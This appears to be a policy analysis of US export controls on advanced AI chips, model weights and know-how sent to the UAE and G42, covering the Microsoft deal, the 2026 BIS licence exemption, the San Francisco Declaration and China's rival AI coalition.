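G42 used to work closely with Chinese companies. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired a congressional committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42 because of alleged links to China's military. G42 denied the allegations. According to Vandenbroeck, G42 began to replace its Huawei equipment after Washington told buyers of advanced chips in 2023 to distance themselves from Chinese companies under American sanctions.

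Replacing the equipment makes theft harder because it removes any hidden access the supplier built in. But G42 could still choose to share what it has, or rent its computers to a Chinese company that wants to train a model in Abu Dhabi. To reduce those risks, G42 also had to change whom it worked with.

### What G42 promised Microsoft

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE on strict security terms. According to CEPA, an American research institute, G42 had to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. The requirement to cut ties with engineers is unusual because it deals directly with know-how, stopping engineers who leave from learning more at G42, although they keep what they have already learned.

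The companies described G42's assurances as binding but did not publish the text, so outsiders depend on what executives and officials disclose. In May 2024 Smith said G42 would check who its customers were. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could claim financial penalties through arbitration in London without relying on Emirati courts, and could pursue G42's assets in other countries.

Few suppliers have a penalty this practical. However, Microsoft decides whether to claim it, and it owns part of G42 and earns money from the partnership. Microsoft could knowingly overlook a breach, as the Reagan administration did with Pakistan.

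Smith said that weights were at risk of theft because they could not yet stay encrypted while a chip was using them. He said Microsoft was therefore considering a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre that few people could enter. Neither company seems to have announced any limit on use by the UAE's own armed forces.

CEPA says this deal inspired the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have capped chip purchases by the UAE and most other countries, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University.

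### A campus in Abu Dhabi

President Donald Trump visited Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The American and Emirati governments announced a data centre campus there with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, cites reports of a limit of 500,000 advanced chips a year. G42 would receive a fifth of them, and American companies that run data centres on the campus would receive the rest.

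G42 would get 100,000 chips a year, a fifth of the total. Even if these were no faster than H100s, together they could perform 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights, in about four weeks. G42's promises matter much more for these chips than for the four-fifths that would go to American companies, because G42 decides who uses the chips it owns, while the American companies can check their own customers and cut them off.

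The White House said the UAE had promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to protect American technology against diversion. Export officials mostly use "diversion" for goods that reach the wrong country or user, so the second promise was about onward transfer, not military use. The UAE also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

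The governments do not appear to have published the full agreement. CEPA was unsure whether the Trump administration would repeat the 2024 conditions on Chinese ties, or whether the UAE would follow them. It also described the agency responsible for enforcement as understaffed and underfunded. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* urged the United States to set clear conditions for Emirati and Saudi buyers and listed the misuse of advanced AI models among the risks.

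*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares four Gulf deals. The deals vary significantly in how much operational control American companies keep and how clear the governance is. G42's 2024 promises to Microsoft are therefore little guide to what it promised for the chips it buys itself.

AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, noted that export licences came slowly in 2025. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department's announcement did not specify these requirements.

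### Chips without a licence

On 10 July 2026, BIS dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved buyers. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), also moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries. Some buyers can now use the Strategic Trade Authorization exception, which covers many military and dual-use items.

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced chips | Strategic Trade Authorization | End of approval |
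|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None stated |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence needed, with favourable review | No | Not applicable |
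| Other companies, including state-owned ones and government contractors | Licence needed | No | Not applicable |

Companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser, and BIS considers the applicant's compliance record. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their status.

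Officials also usually write their conditions into the licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department could tie its approval to security and reporting requirements. The July rule lists no such requirements for G42's chips, though an unpublished agreement might. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, which means about 50 fewer chances to examine a buyer before the goods leave.

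Several controls on onward transfer remain. BIS still requires a licence for advanced chips going to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips stay in the UAE, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Since November 2026, a data centre that rents a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies has also needed a licence. The law firm Steptoe adds that approved buyers are still subject to BIS's restrictions on particular end uses and users, and that the State Department has not relaxed its separate arms rules.

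The July rule is permissive about military use. The UAE's Ministry of Defence and armed forces can buy advanced chips without a licence, and BIS hopes that the wider exception will make the Emirati military more useful to the United States in the region. BIS also lifted special restrictions on items for Emirati missiles and drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more. The United States wants its technology to strengthen the Emirati military, whereas Canada gave India a reactor for peaceful purposes only.

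BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who can visit buyers. Suppose the officer chose 400 serial numbers at random from G42's 100,000 chips and found all 400 chips in place. By the sampling arithmetic used for data centres, BIS could then be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 750 chips were missing. BIS now treats roughly that much computing power as significant when a foreign data centre serves Chinese companies. If G42 let the officer choose the numbers and go to the racks without delay, a few days of counting could therefore rule out large-scale smuggling from G42, but it would not show who was using the chips.

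### What the United States received

BIS gives several reasons for the rule. The UAE has worked with the United States against Iran for decades and played what BIS calls a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the American military operation against Iran. The United States named it a Major Defense Partner in 2024. According to BIS, the UAE has invested more than $1 trillion in the United States and is a regional leader in controlling sensitive exports. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also mentions the revenue for American technology companies.

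Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) object in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing its controls so much. The objection is fair judging by the rule itself, in which BIS mostly lists things the UAE had already done or was already doing and announces no new Emirati promise about China, military use or the protection of models.

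A defender of the rule could reply that allies often return favours without a contract, and that the UAE had earned a favour during the war. The UAE had also promised in 2025 to invest in American data centres to match its own. BIS also keeps some leverage, because G42's approval expires after nine months and its chips will eventually need replacing.

But rewarding the UAE for its help against Iran makes the remaining promises harder to enforce. If BIS found that an Emirati agency had passed chips to China, American commanders who needed Emirati bases and cooperation would have a strong reason to oppose a penalty. Pakistan was in a similar position in the 1980s.

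The United States obtained stricter promises from the UAE in a 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement under Section 123. The UAE accepted a programme condition, giving up uranium enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. The agreement's text is public, and IAEA inspectors visit the country's nuclear sites. The AI arrangement has nothing comparable, perhaps because the United States never asked for it.

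### Conditions on weights and know-how

The July rule covers chips, servers, and related software and technology, but sets no conditions on AI model weights. BIS had stopped enforcing its control on closed weights in May 2025, and removed it in November 2026. So if G42 trains a large closed model on American chips, no general American control on weights now stops it from giving that model to a Chinese company, though an unpublished promise or a rule about a particular use or user might.

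American companies could keep control of their own models' weights at the campus. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate a cluster there called Stargate UAE, which G42 is building. If OpenAI puts its models on the cluster, it would protect the weights and rely on G42 and the Emirati authorities to secure the site. The parties have published little about how they divide responsibility for security.

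The United States tightened its policy on AI models shortly before it loosened its policy on chips. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals, including Emiratis, from two Anthropic models, and it lifted the controls about ten days before the July rule. At a meeting about AI supply chains in late June, a State Department representative defended the restriction by arguing that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

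This difference makes some sense, because the Commerce Department feared that someone could misuse those models immediately, while a buyer needs months and skilled staff to train a comparable model on new chips. But G42 has the staff and the time, so controls on American models will restrain it less as its own models improve.

Know-how has the fewest public conditions, and the main one is the 2024 promise to cut ties with Chinese engineers. American rules also let exporters send some controlled software and technology to the UAE without a licence if they first obtain a written assurance about re-export. The assurance can also cover the direct product of the technology. It is similar to the consent clause that A would want for derived models, but it applies only to listed technology, which excludes most general methods for training AI.

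Emirati laboratories also publish some of their work. In September 2025 the UAE released K2 Think, an open-source reasoning model built on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download K2 Think, including companies in China. The release broke no known promise, and there is no public sign that the model contains secret American methods. But it shows how quickly a method could spread if an engineer learned it from an American partner and used it in an open model. An agreement on know-how would have to cover publication, or G42 could give a method away unintentionally.

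### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the UAE made a broader public commitment by signing the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, a coalition that includes the UAE and that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration's aim as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

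The declaration covers more than chips. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports the State Department's account of the text, in which sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, production inputs and manufacturing capabilities essential to supply chains for "Super Intelligence". They include technologies that could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage through theft, illicit transfer or acquisition. Model weights would fit under software and training methods under knowledge, although the account mentions neither.

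This definition covers two of A's three worries, theft and illicit transfer. The military danger it describes comes from hostile outsiders, so it does not cover a signatory that uses shared technology in its own army.

The signatories also plan five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of advanced AI in important industries
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- safe harbours and hubs for secure supply chains
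- the security and resilience of advanced AI

The signatories are most likely to turn the definition into rules about weights and know-how in the last group. For now, the declaration contains no treaty obligations and, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that it leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments and how the public can judge the results. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of national policies, so a company in the UAE would still be bound only by Emirati law, American export rules and its own contracts.

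The declaration could still be useful. The signatories affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", which is true when several states hold the same weights, because a thief needs to steal them from only one. They have also agreed on which kinds of technology deserve protection, whereas India and Canada never agreed on the meaning of "peaceful". But A could not suspend a recipient for breaching a duty that the text does not contain.

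### China's response and the pressure to choose

China's Foreign Ministry responded to the declaration by repeating that AI is a common asset of humanity and that governments should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive blocs. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that separating supply chains would raise costs, slow development and close markets to companies elsewhere. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the warning about costs is reasonable. The article also quotes a Spanish research institute, which in January called the original Pax Silica text a statement of principles "still without an implementation mechanism".

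China has started its own coalition. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, agreed with China to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Fortune (2026). China's president, Xi Jinping, promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. The offer gives recipients another source of know-how if American terms seem too strict.

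The State Department responded by drafting a letter warning countries that they would lose their place in the American coalition if they joined the Chinese framework, as Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported in August. *U.S. Drafts Ultimatum for Allies Joining China's AI Bloc* (2026), which summarises the Reuters report, adds that the letter was for the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI opportunity, including members of Pax Silica. According to Park Ji-eun (2026), of the Korean outlet inews24, the department had not yet sent the letter and could still change it. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both sides.

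This would be an unusual programme condition, because a country could guard every American chip perfectly and still lose its place over an organisation it had joined. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in China's state-owned Global Times, cites Chinese observers who call the demand a futile gamble. The threat has a practical advantage for Washington, because a country's memberships are public, whereas the spread of a training method is hard to trace. However, membership is a poor guide to whether a country protects what it receives, since a government could leave the Chinese body and still let its companies sell to China.

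### Scoring the arrangement

The scores below reflect what the governments and companies have made public. Private agreements may be stricter.

| Promise | Conditions on chips | Conditions on weights and know-how | Public evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No onward transfer | Fairly strong, because re-export to China and sales to Chinese-owned companies need a licence | Weak, mainly the unpublished 2024 assurances | Reports of chip smuggling from the UAE in early 2025, with no public link to G42 |
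| No military use | Almost absent, except for limits on uses such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | None announced | None, but there is little to breach |
| Protection from theft | Partial, with requirements that officials mention but do not publish | Unclear, and probably different in each contract | No publicly known theft |

The most serious evidence concerns onward transfer. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report, cites a source who said in February 2025 that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still operating in the UAE at the time. The smuggling predated the campus agreement, so it can't have breached it, and the source did not accuse the Emirati government. It does show that people in the UAE had the opportunity to divert chips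 and customers to supply.

BIS's decision in July 2026 is some evidence in the UAE's favour, since BIS has an officer there and sees intelligence that the public does not. But BIS was also justifying a decision that the administration wanted for military and commercial reasons. When BIS tightened its chip rules for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries in November because of diversion, it did not add the UAE. The UAE's omission is weaker evidence than it seems, because unapproved buyers there already needed a licence.

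The lack of any known breach is very weak evidence that model weights and know-how are secure, because BIS's officer could not detect copying and neither government publishes the results of checks on G42. Before G42's approval expires in April 2027, BIS could ask for a public statement of what the company has promised about models and staff, and who has checked those promises.
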